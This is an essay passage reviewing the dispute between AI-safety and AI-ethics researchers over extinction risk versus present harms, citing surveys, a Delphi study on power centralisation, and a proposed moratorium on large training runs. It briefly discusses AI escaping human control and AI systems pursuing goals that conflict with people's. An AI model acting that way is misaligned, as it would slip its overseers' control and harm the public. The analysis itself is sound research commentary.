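Kulveit and colleagues cite some social science, including Tilly on states, Michael Lipsky on the discretion of front-line officials, and the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt on smart technologies. They also cite a paper from an AI ethics conference arguing that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. But they mostly leave out the scholars who study how data companies gain power and how software manages workers. Those scholars could have told them about workers like Aisha, who have almost no influence even though employers need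 them.

Most of the missing scholars' best-known work appeared before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published in January 2025, so it could not have cited the paper. Some later writers discuss it. Jedlička criticises its neglect of organised resistance, and Arbel and his co-authors answer the objection that the AI-run companies they propose would hasten the process it describes.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

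The complaint that the two communities compete became prominent in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, but many people who worked on AI policy criticised it. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) sets out both sides' grievances and argues against dividing people into two camps.

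Critics said that warnings about extinction drew money and attention away from people whom algorithms were already harming. They also thought the warnings helped AI companies recruit staff and influence regulation. Some safety researchers denied that they had more resources than their critics, and worried that dealing only with present harms would be futile if AI then caused a catastrophe.

According to the essay, the main disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will consider money spent on preventing it wasted, while someone who thinks it is one in ten will consider current spending far too low.

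The complaint is partly about public concern and partly about money and officials' time. The evidence does not support the part about public concern. In survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), people who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

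Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. They then showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages each and asked them to choose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

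This suggests that warnings about extinction compete poorly for public attention. But the test forced people to choose between messages, so it can't show whether hearing one warning makes them care less about another. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one odd sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Messages about inequality also did poorly, which should worry critics of corporate power.

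Neither project measured funding or lawmakers' time. Suppose a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI a year. If it devotes four to loss of control, it has at most six left for welfare software, even if its members worry about both. But warnings about loss of control might persuade it to hold 20 hearings and devote ten to each subject. To learn which happens more often, researchers would need grant records and hearing schedules from before and after 2023.

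Roytburg and Miller believe the division has already affected policy. They complain that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness. That seems a little harsh, since the interim version of the best-known report reproduced Raji and colleagues' list of product failures.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, want to use concern about jobs and children to build support for measures against AI risks, including catastrophic ones. This could bring more attention to present harms, but it could also become what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call superficial co-optation, in which people invoke the other side's concerns without changing their own priorities. For example, a campaign that recruited worried parents and then lobbied only for tests of superintelligence would deserve that criticism.

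### What risk specialists think about concentrated power

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to assess 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

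One of the risks was power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and resources among those who own it or have access to it. On average, the experts gave this an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures, and 11% if they took practical, affordable ones. The corresponding figures for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's were about 17% and 9%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

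These specialists therefore seem to take the danger from AI's owners about as seriously as the danger from misaligned systems. They also thought that users and the general public were most vulnerable to AI risks and that developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them, and most scholars outside AI safety would agree.

The percentages themselves deserve little trust. A financial loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of annual world output, was enough to count as catastrophic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and the experts estimated probabilities only for risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The comparison between risks is more useful, although the uncertainty range for power centralisation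 is 12% to 25%.

Saeri and colleagues draw on both literatures to explain why power centralisation would remain dangerous even with practical measures in place. They cite Kulveit and colleagues for the idea that strikes, consumer choice and votes may lose force as AI replaces people, and Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* for the view that competition policy and labour protection matter here. They add that technical safeguards can't solve the problem.

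### Attempts to bring them together

In 2023 people from the two fields met informally alongside conferences, and Stanford hosted a workshop on sociotechnical AI safety. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now combines both fields in its name, but Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tended to separate them. They want conferences to hold joint sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. This rule would produce more joint papers, but researchers might add a co-author just to qualify. A shared problem, such as a safeguard that protects one group and harms another, gives researchers a better reason to cooperate.

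The AI Now Institute remains sceptical of extinction warnings. In November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf contrasted them with the established field of risk assessment, which has rigorous standards and methods, according to the institute's summary of her comments to WIRED. In October, her colleague Kate Brennan tried to move a New York Times discussion from "abstract risk" to the harm companies cause now. The institute's researchers also address AI systems that misbehave. Boyan Milanov, for instance, blamed companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice.

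Khlaaf's demand for rigour is reasonable. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft's brakes will fail because they have tested many brakes, whereas nobody has comparable records for superhuman AI. But a lack of records doesn't mean the danger is small. Regulators wouldn't let an airline carry passengers in an untested aircraft just because nobody has shown that it would crash.

Some progressives have recently changed their minds about loss of control. In a 2026 opinion piece published by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, a long-time activist against war and racism wrote that AI had once seemed less urgent than either. After that year's incidents with AI agents, the activist called the race to build more powerful AI "the most urgent threat humanity faces". The activist also pointed out that an AI system could obey a dictator or a company perfectly and still harm everyone else.

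The activist wants a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest models until developers meet enforceable standards on safety, labour and the environment. Hospitals and universities could still build the ordinary computing they need. A company would have to prove that it could control a system more capable than humanity before trying to build one. Someone who finds predictions of extinction unconvincing could still support that rule, because it puts the burden of proof on the company.
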